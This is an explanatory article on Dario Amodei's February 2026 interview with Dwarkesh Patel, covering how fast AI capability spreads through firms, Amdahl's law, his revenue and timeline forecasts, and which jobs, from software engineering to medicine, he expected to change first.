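# Dario Amodei on how fast AI will spread through the economy: the February 2026 Dwarkesh Patel interview

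## The interview and the question it raised

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would spread through the economy faster than any earlier technology, though not instantly. He was trying to explain why most offices ran much as they had before even though AI models could match professionals at a fair amount of office work, which puzzled many people that winter.

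Amodei has a background in biology and came to AI safety and business through OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, he recalled that around 2019 and 2020 he and a group of colleagues at OpenAI noticed that fairly simple algorithms get better at cognitive tasks across the board when given more data and computation. Researchers now call this pattern the scaling laws. The group left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Amodei left partly because he thought OpenAI gave too little attention to safety, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

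Patel had interviewed Amodei three years earlier, and he came to the second conversation with a view of his own. He had written an essay on what AI models still could not learn, which was so well known that other interviewers kept asking Amodei about it. Both men also argued partly from private evidence. Amodei drew on Anthropic's sales figures and the habits of its engineers, while Patel drew on his attempts over several years to build AI tools for his podcast.

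Patel released the interview on Friday 13 February 2026 under the title *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. It runs for 142 minutes, and four segments on the economy take up a little over half of that, from about the thirteenth minute to the ninety-first. Patel called the first "Is diffusion cope?", "cope" being internet slang for a comforting excuse. The next two cover whether AI has to learn on the job as people do and why Anthropic did not buy more computing power, and a long fourth segment covers how AI companies will ever make a profit. The opening minutes deal with how developers train models, and the last fifty or so with regulation, China and the principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The business press focused on the finances. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reported the day after the release that Amodei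 was confident the technology would arrive soon and less certain when the economic returns would follow.

### Skilled models, unchanged offices

In the earlier interview, Patel had asked Amodei what to expect in three years. Amodei had predicted systems that would be hard to tell from a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation. Patel agreed that this had come true, but he was dissatisfied because he had assumed that such a system would automate large parts of white-collar work, and it had not.

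Two sets of figures from the same winter show the puzzle on a larger scale. The first is from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), published in December, which reports the new model's results on GDPval. This test consists of knowledge-work tasks from 44 occupations, such as producing a sales presentation, an accounting spreadsheet or a schedule for an urgent-care clinic. Expert judges compared the model's work with a professional's. GPT-5.2 won or tied in 70.9% of the comparisons and won outright in 49.8%. GPT-5, only four months older, had won or tied in 38.8%. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.2 did the tasks at more than eleven times the professionals' speed and under 1% of their cost.

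The second set is from the workplace. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of their firms used AI. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a forty-hour week, and nine in ten said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The researchers separately surveyed American employees, who averaged a similar 1.8 hours, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026).

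The difference between the two sets of figures shouldn't all be attributed to delay. OpenAI wrote the test, ran it and sells the model. More importantly, GDPval consists of well-specified tasks, meaning that somebody has already worked out what needs doing and gathered the materials, which is a large part of the work in many jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch*, by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists several other reasons why test scores tend to run ahead of economic effects: designers favor tasks that are easy to grade, they often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do, and developers sometimes train for the test. GDPval avoids some of these problems because human judges compare the model directly with professionals, but it still doesn't test the work of specifying a task.

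However, the survey asked about the past three years, and for most of that time the models were a good deal worse than GPT-5.2. An executive who reported no effect between 2023 and 2025 may mainly be describing the models of 2023 and 2024. The same executives expected modest effects over the next three years, averaging a 1.4% rise in productivity and a 0.7% cut in employment.

Both discounts together still don't explain everything. The 1.5 hours a week describes current use. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 corporate executives for a paper published in May, three months after the interview, and still found adoption "widespread but shallow" at most firms, where it mostly meant paying for subscriptions.

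### Capability and diffusion

The argument between Amodei and Patel depends on the distinction between capability and diffusion. Capability is what a model can do when it is set up well, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from first availability to ordinary use across firms and households.

Suppose a company releases a coding assistant on a Monday. A programmer who runs a small business installs it that afternoon. At a large food distributor, the legal department first has to read the contract, the security team has to approve the software, and someone has to persuade a manager who has never written code that it is worth the money. The distributor's programmers first open the tool a year later. The capability existed on Monday, but its diffusion to the distributor took a year. Amodei used nearly the same example in the interview, telling Patel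 that individual developers and young startups adopt products like Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, many months before a large enterprise "that does food sales" does.

The example is simpler than most real cases because it assumes that the tool works, and usually nobody can be sure of that. An accounts office might still reconcile its ledgers by hand every month. If a model could do the job tomorrow given access to the right files, the office is waiting on diffusion. But if the model would get most of the entries right, miss the supplier who always invoices twice, and never learn to watch for him, the office is waiting on capability. In a survey, both offices would appear as firms that barely use AI. The two causes become even harder to separate over time. By the end of the distributor's year, the vendor will have replaced the assistant with a better one, so the programmers will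 start late but with an improved tool.

Some obstacles are hard to classify as problems of either diffusion or capability. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told an interviewer that even as models improve, their rollout in companies can stall for "human reasons". The Decoder lists the ones she gave, which are that managing change takes time, procurement is slow, and the specific uses often remain unclear. The first two are plainly problems of diffusion. The third is more ambiguous, since a firm may see no use for a model because it hasn't looked, or because the model isn't yet much good for anything the firm does. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, point out in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks are not worth what a top model costs to run. A firm that decides against using a top model for that reason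 is neither slow to adopt AI nor short of a capable tool.

### "Country of geniuses" and "end of the exponential"

Amodei has his own name for the level of capability he is waiting for: a "country of geniuses in a data center". It comes from an essay of 2024 about the good that AI might do. He dislikes the usual term, artificial general intelligence or AGI, and prefers "powerful AI", which Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, defined by six properties:

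- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
- It has every means of working that a person has at a computer, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet.
- It can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and carry it out alone, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
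- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its owner can run millions of copies at once, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed.
- The copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or together, as colleagues do.

In the phrase "country of geniuses", "geniuses" refers to the first property and "country" to the last two. All six properties describe what the system can do. A system could meet the definition before anyone bought it, trusted it or reorganized a department around it, so a country of geniuses could in principle exist for some time before most firms made much use of it. Amodei allowed for such a delay in the same essay. He rejected the idea that such a system would transform the world within seconds or days, because experiments, hardware and human institutions take time, but he thought it equally implausible that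 so much intelligence would add very little. In January 2026 he repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of such AI, and wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further (Amodei, 2026).

Amodei did not think the country of geniuses had arrived. If it had, he told Patel, everyone in the room would know it, and so would everyone in Washington. When Patel brought up people who say that AI is basically at AGI already and that only slow diffusion hides it, Amodei disagreed. So on his account, offices looked the same in February 2026 partly because diffusion was slow and partly because the models were not yet good enough.

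His other phrase, "the end of the exponential," appears in the interview's title. Amodei meant the approaching point where models match or exceed people at nearly all cognitive work. He had watched them go from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student, and then start on doctoral and professional work. The phrase is easy to misread, because an exponential grows by a constant factor in each period, and being near the end of one would normally mean that growth is about to slow. He didn't define the phrase when he used it, but six days later, in a speech in New Delhi, he described the same curve and said, as NDTV reported, that only a small number of years remained before AI surpassed most humans at most cognitive tasks.

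Near the close of the interview, Amodei told Patel that he expected models to keep getting smarter even after the country of geniuses. But he suggested that the extra intelligence may become less valuable, because once AI has solved human biology, harder and more obscure mathematics may be all that is left for it to do.

### Four answers

People who agree that AI has become highly capable still disagree about how fast it will spread through the economy. Amodei expects capability to keep growing very fast and diffusion to follow close behind, slower than the growth in capability but faster than the diffusion of any earlier technology. Patel suspects that most of what people call slow diffusion is missing capability, since firms go to the trouble of hiring people all the time and would surely hire an AI that could learn a job as a person does. Others expect adoption to take decades however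 good the models become, as it did with earlier general-purpose technologies. Still others expect almost no delay, because an AI that could improve itself could also remove any obstacles to its adoption.

Newer models have replaced the ones they were arguing about in February. GPT-5.2 had solved 14.6% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier, as Latent Space reported. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, and independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer. Williams (2026) describes this in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Also in November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra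 at real work?*, tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on tasks from Epoch AI's offices. None of them met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

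## Amodei's view: two fast curves, one behind the other

Amodei told Patel that he was steering between two extremes. At one extreme, people think AI will make little progress and take forever to spread. He complained that "economic diffusion" had become a buzzword they use to explain why AI won't advance or why its advances won't matter. At the other, people start from recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next. In what he admitted was a caricature, Amodei said they extend the curve upward until, a few nanoseconds later, there are Dyson spheres (hypothetical structures that capture a star's entire energy output) around the sun.

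Amodei thinks AI capability is rising along a steep exponential and diffusion is following on an exponential of its own, which he described as "not instant, not slow, much faster than any previous technology". His main evidence for fast diffusion was Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year for three years.

Amodei gave no equation, but a simple example shows how firms can adopt AI quickly while their offices look unchanged. If the value of the work that models could do grew tenfold every year and firms always ran one year behind, they would only ever get a tenth of that value, even though the amount they got also grew tenfold a year. If the technology improved by only 10% a year, firms with the same lag would miss about 9% of the possible value, and hardly anyone would notice. So a lag that is short by historical standards can leave most of a fast-moving technology unused.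 The tenfold figure is borrowed from Anthropic's revenue, and nobody knows how fast the potential value has grown.

### What holds up a large firm

A developer working alone can install Claude Code and start using it the same day. Amodei saw no good reason why a developer at a large company should take longer. The delay comes from what the company does before it lets the developer start.

The legal department has to review the terms. Claude Code has to pass security and compliance checks, which matter a good deal for software that reads a company's source code and can run commands on its machines. Someone has to set up access for every user. Senior leaders also have to approve the spending, which is $50 million in Amodei's example. He described them as forward-looking but further away from the AI revolution, so they have to learn what Claude Code is and why it would make the company more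 productive. They then have to explain the decision to people two levels below them and work out how to roll the tool out to 3,000 developers. If both numbers belong to the same company, it would spend nearly $17,000 per developer, which gives its leaders good reason to look closely.

After buying the tool, the company has to manage the change in how people do their jobs, and alter security permissions before the tool can do much. Amodei also imagined an old piece of software that runs checks before each release and doesn't fit the new way of working. He said the model can rewrite it, but somebody has to tell it to. That person also has to know that the old software exists and is in the way, and in a large company finding that out may take longer than the rewriting.

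Most of these steps depend on people's calendars, so a better model doesn't shorten them directly, but it can make buyers impatient. Amodei said many enterprises found Claude Code so productive that they took shortcuts in their usual procurement. They moved much faster than when Anthropic sold them only its API, the interface through which a customer's own software calls the model. Even so, he said, Claude Code is "not an infinitely compelling product", and he didn't think the country of geniuses would be one either. He thought it might be compelling enough for revenue already in the hundreds of billions of dollars to keep growing three- to tenfold a year, which no company has ever managed.

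Individual developers and young startups skip nearly all of this, which is why they are so far ahead of large enterprises. At a startup with five employees, the person who wants the tool may also read the contract and pay the bill. *Read With Me*, Chiang's notes on an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos, reports that Amodei made the same comparison there.

Startups also limit how long the large firms can wait. Amodei's January essay, as Ojha summarizes it in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, argues that startups will act as "glue" between the models and hesitant incumbents, and will replace the incumbents where that fails. Whole organizations might then disappear before individual jobs do, because much more productive firms with far fewer workers would take their customers. This is more convincing for some industries than for others. A startup can undercut a software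 vendor within months, but it needs a license to replace a bank, and warehouses and trucks to replace a food distributor.

Amodei said that Anthropic discusses these obstacles every day, so he is well placed to know what slows down companies that want to buy. He is less well placed to know why other companies don't want to, because Anthropic's sales staff may never hear again from a firm that tried the tool and gave it up because it wasn't useful. He also conceded that some of the delay came from the models, which were not yet reliable enough at operating a computer.

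The lags can be longer outside office work. Amodei compared the arrival of the country of geniuses to a starting gun, because even if AI can in principle cure every disease, somebody still has to do the biology, manufacture the drugs and get them through the regulators. He estimated that the Covid vaccine took a year and a half to reach everyone, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio in remote places decades after its vaccine came out. He called polio the hardest case and expected most economic diffusion to be easier. He would "tack on another year or two" for robotics.

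### Amdahl's law

Amodei had another reason to expect delay, which applies even inside a firm that uses AI for everything it can. Patel asked why the company with the best coding model didn't pull away from its rivals. Amodei replied that coding models were speeding up the work by perhaps 15–20% in total, up from about 5% six months earlier, when it was too small to matter. He expected the speedup to keep growing. But he said that because of Amdahl's law, a company has to remove whatever prevents it from closing the loop, meaning the last steps that still need a person.

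Amdahl's law comes from computer engineering. It gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of the job gets faster. Let p be the share of the original time that this part took, and let s be the number of times faster it now runs. Then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the new time as a share of the old. It is the sum of 1 − p, the part nobody has sped up, and p/s, the time AI now takes to do the rest.

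If AI does nine hours of a ten-hour job ten times faster, those nine hours shrink to 54 minutes. The tenth hour still takes an hour, so the whole job takes an hour and 54 minutes, which is about 5.3 times faster. If AI does only five of the ten hours at that speed, those five shrink to 30 minutes and the other five don't change, so the whole job is only about 1.8 times faster. The table gives the overall speed-up for these and other cases.

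| Share of the job that AI does | AI works 10 times faster | AI works 100 times faster | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Making AI ten times faster again adds almost nothing where it does half of the job, but multiplies the gain by more than five where it does 99%. So two firms can buy the same new model and get very different results, depending on how much of their work still needs people. This is why closing the loop matters so much to Amodei. It is also a second reason a jump in capability might barely show up in the economy for a while.

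The formula can also estimate AI's share of the work from the overall speedup. If AI does its part ten times faster and the whole speeds up by 15–20%, that part made up only about 14–19% of the original work. Yet Amodei said in the same interview that AI was writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic. Both figures can be right if writing code is a small part of building an AI model and most of the time goes to planning experiments, waiting for them to run and checking the results.

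By June he put the gain at 20–30% and still described it as growing exponentially, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), a Chinese report on a later interview. At the midpoint of each range, the gain had risen by about two percentage points a month both before and after February, which looks more linear than exponential. But these are one man's loose guesses (he prefaced the February one with "I don't know"), so they can't show which kind of growth it is.

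Amodei returned to Amdahl's law in May, on stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, quotes him as saying that if you automate 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill all their time and makes them about ten times as productive. The table gives 5.3 for a similar case because it measures the time one job takes from start to finish. A person who spends one hour on each job, and starts the next while AI is still working on the last, can get through ten times as many jobs if there is demand for that many.

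### Odds and dates

Amodei gave Patel separate forecasts for capability and for diffusion. He put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to disasters that would delay everything, such as turmoil at several AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories. He attributed the other half to the possibility that AI never fully masters tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He thought progress on checkable tasks such as coding already carried over to them, but he was a little less sure that it would carry over completely.

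He said he had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that the country of geniuses would arrive in one to two years, or maybe one to three. That means an even chance by early 2029. His confidence varied during the interview. He raised his 90% for ten years to 95% or 99% half an hour later, and he also spoke of "very high conviction" that it would happen within a few years.

Other people who took fast progress seriously were more doubtful. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long commentary on the January essay, the blogger thezvi put the chance of such a system by the end of 2027 below 10%, though he agreed that nobody could rule it out.

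Amodei was less certain about diffusion. Once the country of geniuses exists, he said, trillions of dollars in revenue could take one or two years to start coming in. He allowed that it might take five, but was skeptical. He found it hard to see how revenue wouldn't reach the trillions before 2030. In the slowest case he found plausible, revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions by 2028, the country of geniuses arrives that year, and diffusion takes another two years.

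These forecasts aren't very consistent. The table adds each lag he mentioned to each arrival date in his one-to-three-year range to show when the trillions would start.

| Country of geniuses arrives | Lag of one year | Lag of two years | Lag of five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2032 |
| 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2033 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2034 |

Only three of the nine combinations give a date before 2030. His slow case, arrival in 2028 and a lag of two years, gives 2030. With a five-year lag, the date is 2032 if the country of geniuses arrives in 2027 and 2033 if it arrives in 2028. The combinations aren't equally likely, and he thought a five-year lag improbable. But he gave only even odds of arrival by early 2029, so there is about a 50% chance of a later arrival, which would make trillions before 2030 very hard to reach.

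The forecast makes more sense if the trillions in revenue don't depend on the country of geniuses. Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei told Patel that existing training methods would get most of the way there, and that this alone was "enough to generate trillions of dollars of revenue" even if some gaps remained. If so, the revenue could arrive first, and the forecast would depend on how useful somewhat weaker models turn out to be rather than on how long revenue lags behind the country of geniuses.

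Trillions in revenue would also be a smaller change than it sounds. Patel estimated that the world pays people more than $50 trillion a year in wages, and $3 trillion would be about 6% of that. (AI that costs a tenth as much as a person could replace far more labor than its revenue suggests.)

Amodei had already applied the same two timelines to jobs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a passage of the January essay in which he expected AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years, while AI "more capable than everyone" might exist in one to two. He attributed the longer range to slow diffusion. thezvi quotes him as saying that he had talked to people from many kinds of enterprise, and that in some places adoption "will take years".

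### Growth of 10–20% a year

Amodei told Patel that with AI "we may get" economic growth of 10–20% a year, the same range as in his 2024 essay. At 10% a year an economy doubles in a little over seven years, and at 20% in just under four. At 2%, a normal rate for a rich country, it takes about 35 years. The executives in the *Firm Data on AI* survey expected a productivity gain of only 1.4% over three years.

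Amodei gave the 10–20% range while explaining why AI companies can't expand at their present rate forever. The industry's computing power was growing about threefold a year, and no economy grows that fast. If computing power made up most of what the economy produces, its growth would have to slow to the economy's growth rate. So 10–20% is also a kind of ceiling, and people who expect an explosion after recursive self-improvement would find it low.

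Amodei worried that growth would be very uneven. It might reach 50% a year in Silicon Valley and the places socially connected to it, while staying close to its current pace everywhere else, partly because people elsewhere had heard less about AI. At Davos, according to Chiang, he imagined a separate economy of roughly ten million people. A single date for AI's spread through the whole economy therefore hides a lot of regional variation.

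### Whether the account could turn out wrong

The two-curve account fits the evidence available in February 2026. Impressive models existed, offices hadn't changed much, startups were ahead of large enterprises, and AI revenue was growing extremely fast from a small base. But an account with an adjustable lag would also fit many other situations. Revenue figures give only the sum of the two delays, so if trillions in revenue arrive in 2033, Amodei could say that the country of geniuses came in 2028 and diffusion took five years, or that it came in 2031 and diffusion took two.

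Separating them would require an agreed date for the arrival of the country of geniuses. People may not easily agree on one, although Amodei thought the arrival would be obvious to everyone except perhaps people in rural areas. His definition includes both proving unsolved theorems and working alone for weeks as a smart employee would. Williams reported that by December a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, but the newest models still fell short of what Epoch AI expects of its own staff. The models did not yet meet the whole definition, but people who judge only by mathematics could disagree for years with those who judge only by office work about when the country of geniuses arrived.

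Amodei has also begun to argue for slowing down. In September he described the exponential growth of AI as a "warning sign that we need to slow down", in the words of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. If AI companies deliberately slow down, the country of geniuses could arrive late for a reason his February odds left out.

Adoption surveys don't help much either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Urges Slower Frontier AI as Adoption Outpaces Earnings Gains* reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted in May and June. Of these, 44% said their organizations were scaling up AI across the whole enterprise, and 37% reported a positive effect on earnings. Amodei would expect use to run ahead of results while firms are still rewriting old software and changing permissions, but so would someone who thinks the models aren't good enough, or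 that every major technology takes decades to pay off.

Amodei gave 2030 as the latest date he found plausible for AI to reach trillions in revenue. If it hasn't done so by 2031, he was wrong about at least one of his two curves. Small firms offer an earlier test, because they have almost none of the obstacles he listed. If those obstacles are the main thing slowing large companies, startups today should look roughly as large companies will in a year or two, with AI already doing much of the work. If small firms with no legal department and no old software still have to hire people for that work, procurement can't be the reason.

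## Which jobs and sectors he expected to change first

Amodei expected software engineering to change first. Other office work would follow once models could operate a computer reliably. Robotics would take a year or two longer, and parts of medicine longer still, because progress there depends largely on patients, factories and regulators.

### Why software came first

Software suits AI models partly because a computer can test whether a program works. An AI company can therefore have a model attempt a huge number of coding problems in training and reward the attempts that pass. Amodei told Patel he was very confident about tasks that can be checked this way. He thought models might do software engineering end to end in a year or two and, when pressed, confirmed that this included setting technical direction and understanding the context of a problem. Computers can also check mathematical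 proofs, and AI's most impressive results since the interview have been in mathematics.

Programmers also write down much of what a newcomer needs to know. A new engineer might spend six months learning a company's code, whereas a model can read the files at the start of a task. Amodei said that models could take in a million tokens (roughly, word fragments) at once, and that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. He rarely heard users of Claude Code complain that it lacked a year's experience at their company. Patel thought this was peculiar to coding, and he has a point, since what an accounts clerk knows about a difficult supplier may never have been written down.

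Developers are also quick to try new tools, and Anthropic's developers were making one for themselves. Early in 2025, Amodei encouraged staff to use the company's coding models in their own research. Claude Code spread so fast inside Anthropic that he decided to launch it publicly. He said this was why Anthropic launched a coding product rather than a pharmaceutical company, which it had none of the resources to run.

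Amodei didn't expect software to stay far ahead. Coding is a large part of AI research, so better coding models should help Anthropic build models that are better at everything else. Once AI models are building their successors, he said, "the whole economy will kind of go at the same pace".

### From 90% of the code to 90% fewer engineers

In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the lines of code within three to six months. By his account, people thought he meant that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers. He told Patel that the two claims were "worlds apart" and laid out the stages between them.

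| Stage | What is left for engineers |
|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of the lines of code | The other lines, and all the work besides writing code |
| AI writes 100% of the lines | Design, set-up, testing, memos, deciding what to build |
| AI does 90% of end-to-end tasks | A tenth of the whole job |
| AI does 100% of today's tasks | New, higher-level tasks, such as managing the AI |
| AI does the new tasks too | Whatever new work turns up after that |
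| Demand for engineers falls by 90% | One job in ten |

The share of code written by AI is the weakest measure of its effect on programming. Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, could also be said to write all the lines of software. Amodei agreed that the share of lines AI writes is different from the gain in productivity. For example, if an engineer spends a whole day finding the one line that makes a program crash and a model then types the correction, AI has written 100% of that day's code but saved the engineer little time.

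Even so, Amodei saw a big difference in productivity between AI writing 90% of the lines and 100%, presumably because an engineer who writes every tenth line has to stay at the keyboard and keep all the details in mind. *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* (Munis, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as saying in February that he hadn't edited a line by hand since November. Even when AI writes every line, other parts of the job remain to be automated. Cherny still checked the code, because he didn't think anyone could yet be "totally hands-off", and he spent more of his time talking to users and working out what to build.

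The last stage depends on the market for software as well as on AI. Even if models could do everything an engineer does today, companies might keep their engineers to manage the models or to take on projects that used to cost too much. Amodei nevertheless told Patel he thought demand for engineers would eventually fall by 90%, though he gave no date. People who misread his forecast got its content and timing wrong, but he does expect roughly the outcome they feared.

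Amodei said the forecast about lines of code came true "at least at some places", citing Anthropic and many of its customers. AI was writing 50% of Google's new code by fall 2025, about when the forecast fell due, and 75% by spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI was writing 20–30% of the code in some projects, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

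Even Anthropic's share is a little uncertain. PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science* puts it at over 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase by May 2026, which suggests a figure below 90%. The same summary reports an eightfold rise in engineers' output per quarter. Three months earlier, Amodei had put the total speed-up from coding models at only 15–20%. If the eightfold figure counts code, most of the extra code probably didn't lead to faster progress.

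### Software engineering by late 2026

The stages were far apart at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in September 2026. AI made 91.3% of the code changes there, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), but it completed only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add a finished change to the shared code) with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the rest, people had to set the direction, correct the model repeatedly or rewrite important parts themselves. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development.

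So AI was writing 90% of the laboratory's code but doing nowhere near 90% of its tasks. The 88% may exaggerate how much people did, though, since a change that took three short messages counts the same as one that an engineer half rewrote. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the October finding, but he may have been thinking of newer models, or counting any help that AI gives to researchers.

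OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to measuring whole tasks. In October, OpenAI's coding agents finished an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with no human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures, along with estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers' agents cost as much as $23,000 a day in computing.

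If both success rates kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, the rate for shorter tasks would reach 90% around the end of 2027 and the rate for longer tasks in the spring of 2028. Amodei's "year or two" for end-to-end software engineering ends in February 2028. His forecast is still possible but looks optimistic, because many engineering projects last far longer than a day and the last few points may be the hardest to gain.

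Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic is further along. Evaluators from the nonprofit METR got unusual access to the company for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

### The remaining 10% and the Jevons paradox

In May 2026, Amodei made an argument that is more encouraging for engineers. He said that when AI does 90% of a job, people expand into the last 10%. Lichtenberg traces this argument to the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok. It is based on the Jevons paradox, which Amodei also mentioned.

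The 19th-century British economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. Each engine burned less coal for the same work, so steam power became cheaper, and people used enough more of it to outweigh the savings. The argument about AI applies the same reasoning to labor. If AI makes a lawyer ten times as productive, legal services become cheaper and more people buy them, possibly enough to increase the number of lawyers needed.

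The effect on jobs depends on how much more people buy. Suppose AI cuts the human work in a piece of software by 90%. The industry then needs as many engineers as before if customers want ten times as much software, but only 30% as many if they want three times as much. Customers might well want ten times as much, since most companies have a long list of programs they would like and can't afford. They are less likely to want ten times as many audits, because a company's accounts need auditing once a year however cheap it gets. Prices also have to fall, because a law firm's clients have no reason to buy more if the firm keeps the savings as profit.

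The protection also weakens as AI improves. When AI does 90% of the work, demand has to grow tenfold to keep everyone employed. At 99% it has to grow a hundredfold, and at 100% no growth in demand is enough, because no part of the job is left for people to do.

Amodei's May remarks depart less from his earlier views than Lichtenberg suggests. Lichtenberg sees a change of story after a year of warnings about white-collar jobs, and wonders whether new evidence or political pressure explains it. But Amodei had already told Patel in February that engineers would find higher-level things to do after AI took over their present tasks. The 90/10 argument describes a middle stage, and the 90% fall in demand comes at the end. If software goes from 90% to 100% automated within a year or two, as Amodei expects, the middle stage won't last long.

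In May, Amodei added the caveat that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, and that straining an economy more than usual could bring "weird behaviors" and "big disruption". Cheaper services create jobs only after customers discover them and workers retrain, which may take years, while a company can lay people off in an afternoon. Amodei said that companies could choose to do the same work with fewer resources or more work with the same resources, and that doing more "requires creativity". The people who gain may also be different from those who lose. Lichtenberg gives the example of a law firm whose partners benefit from growing demand while its first-year associates lose the document review they used to do.

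### Office work and computer use

Amodei thought that one of the main things holding models back outside software was that they were poor at computer use, which means operating ordinary programs as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Much office work happens in programs that a model can't easily reach any other way. To replace one of Patel's video editors, for example, a model would need to use a computer to study past edits and ask the staff questions.

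Amodei measured progress by OSWorld, a test of 369 tasks on a real desktop computer, such as working with files, spreadsheets and settings. He recalled a score of perhaps 15% when Anthropic first released computer use, about fifteen months before the interview, and 65–70% by February 2026. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 66.3% that month, consistent with his figure. Some of the rise may come from a July 2025 rebuild of the test, which fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks. gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8* mentions the rebuild and gives the human score as 72.4%.

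Models passed that human score within months. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official board from early August, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and the best specialized system scored 90.2%.

However, Amodei's condition was that computer use had to "pass a point of reliability", and 86% is not very reliable. If a model succeeds at each task 86% of the time and its failures are independent, it will complete ten tasks in a row only about 22% of the time. Somebody then has to find the mistakes, which can take as long as doing the work.

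The problem is clearer on OSWorld 2.0, a harder version of the benchmark. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with credit for partly finished tasks, but at 41.7% when only fully correct tasks count. (Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading, so these scores aren't directly comparable with others on the list.) Speed has also improved. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Computer use was a much smaller obstacle by late 2026 than in February, but an assistant that fully completes about four in ten long tasks still needs close supervision.

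### Medicine, robots and work that is hard to check

Even if AI finds a cure quickly, patients may wait years for trials, approval, manufacture and delivery. Amodei expected clinical trials to become much faster, though not infinitely fast. Patel noted that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, so better drugs designed by AI could save a lot of time.

Amodei was more worried about drug approval. He thought AI would speed up discovery so much that the approval pipeline would "get jammed up", and he wanted regulators to demand less when a drug's safety and benefits were very clear. He said regulators designed the present system for drugs that barely work and often have serious side effects. But trials are usually how people learn how safe a drug is, and some side effects take years to appear, even if AI designed the drug.

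Delivery can take the longest. Amodei's extreme example is polio, which even the Gates Foundation's efforts haven't eradicated. Smarter AI in a data center would do little to get a vaccine to remote places.

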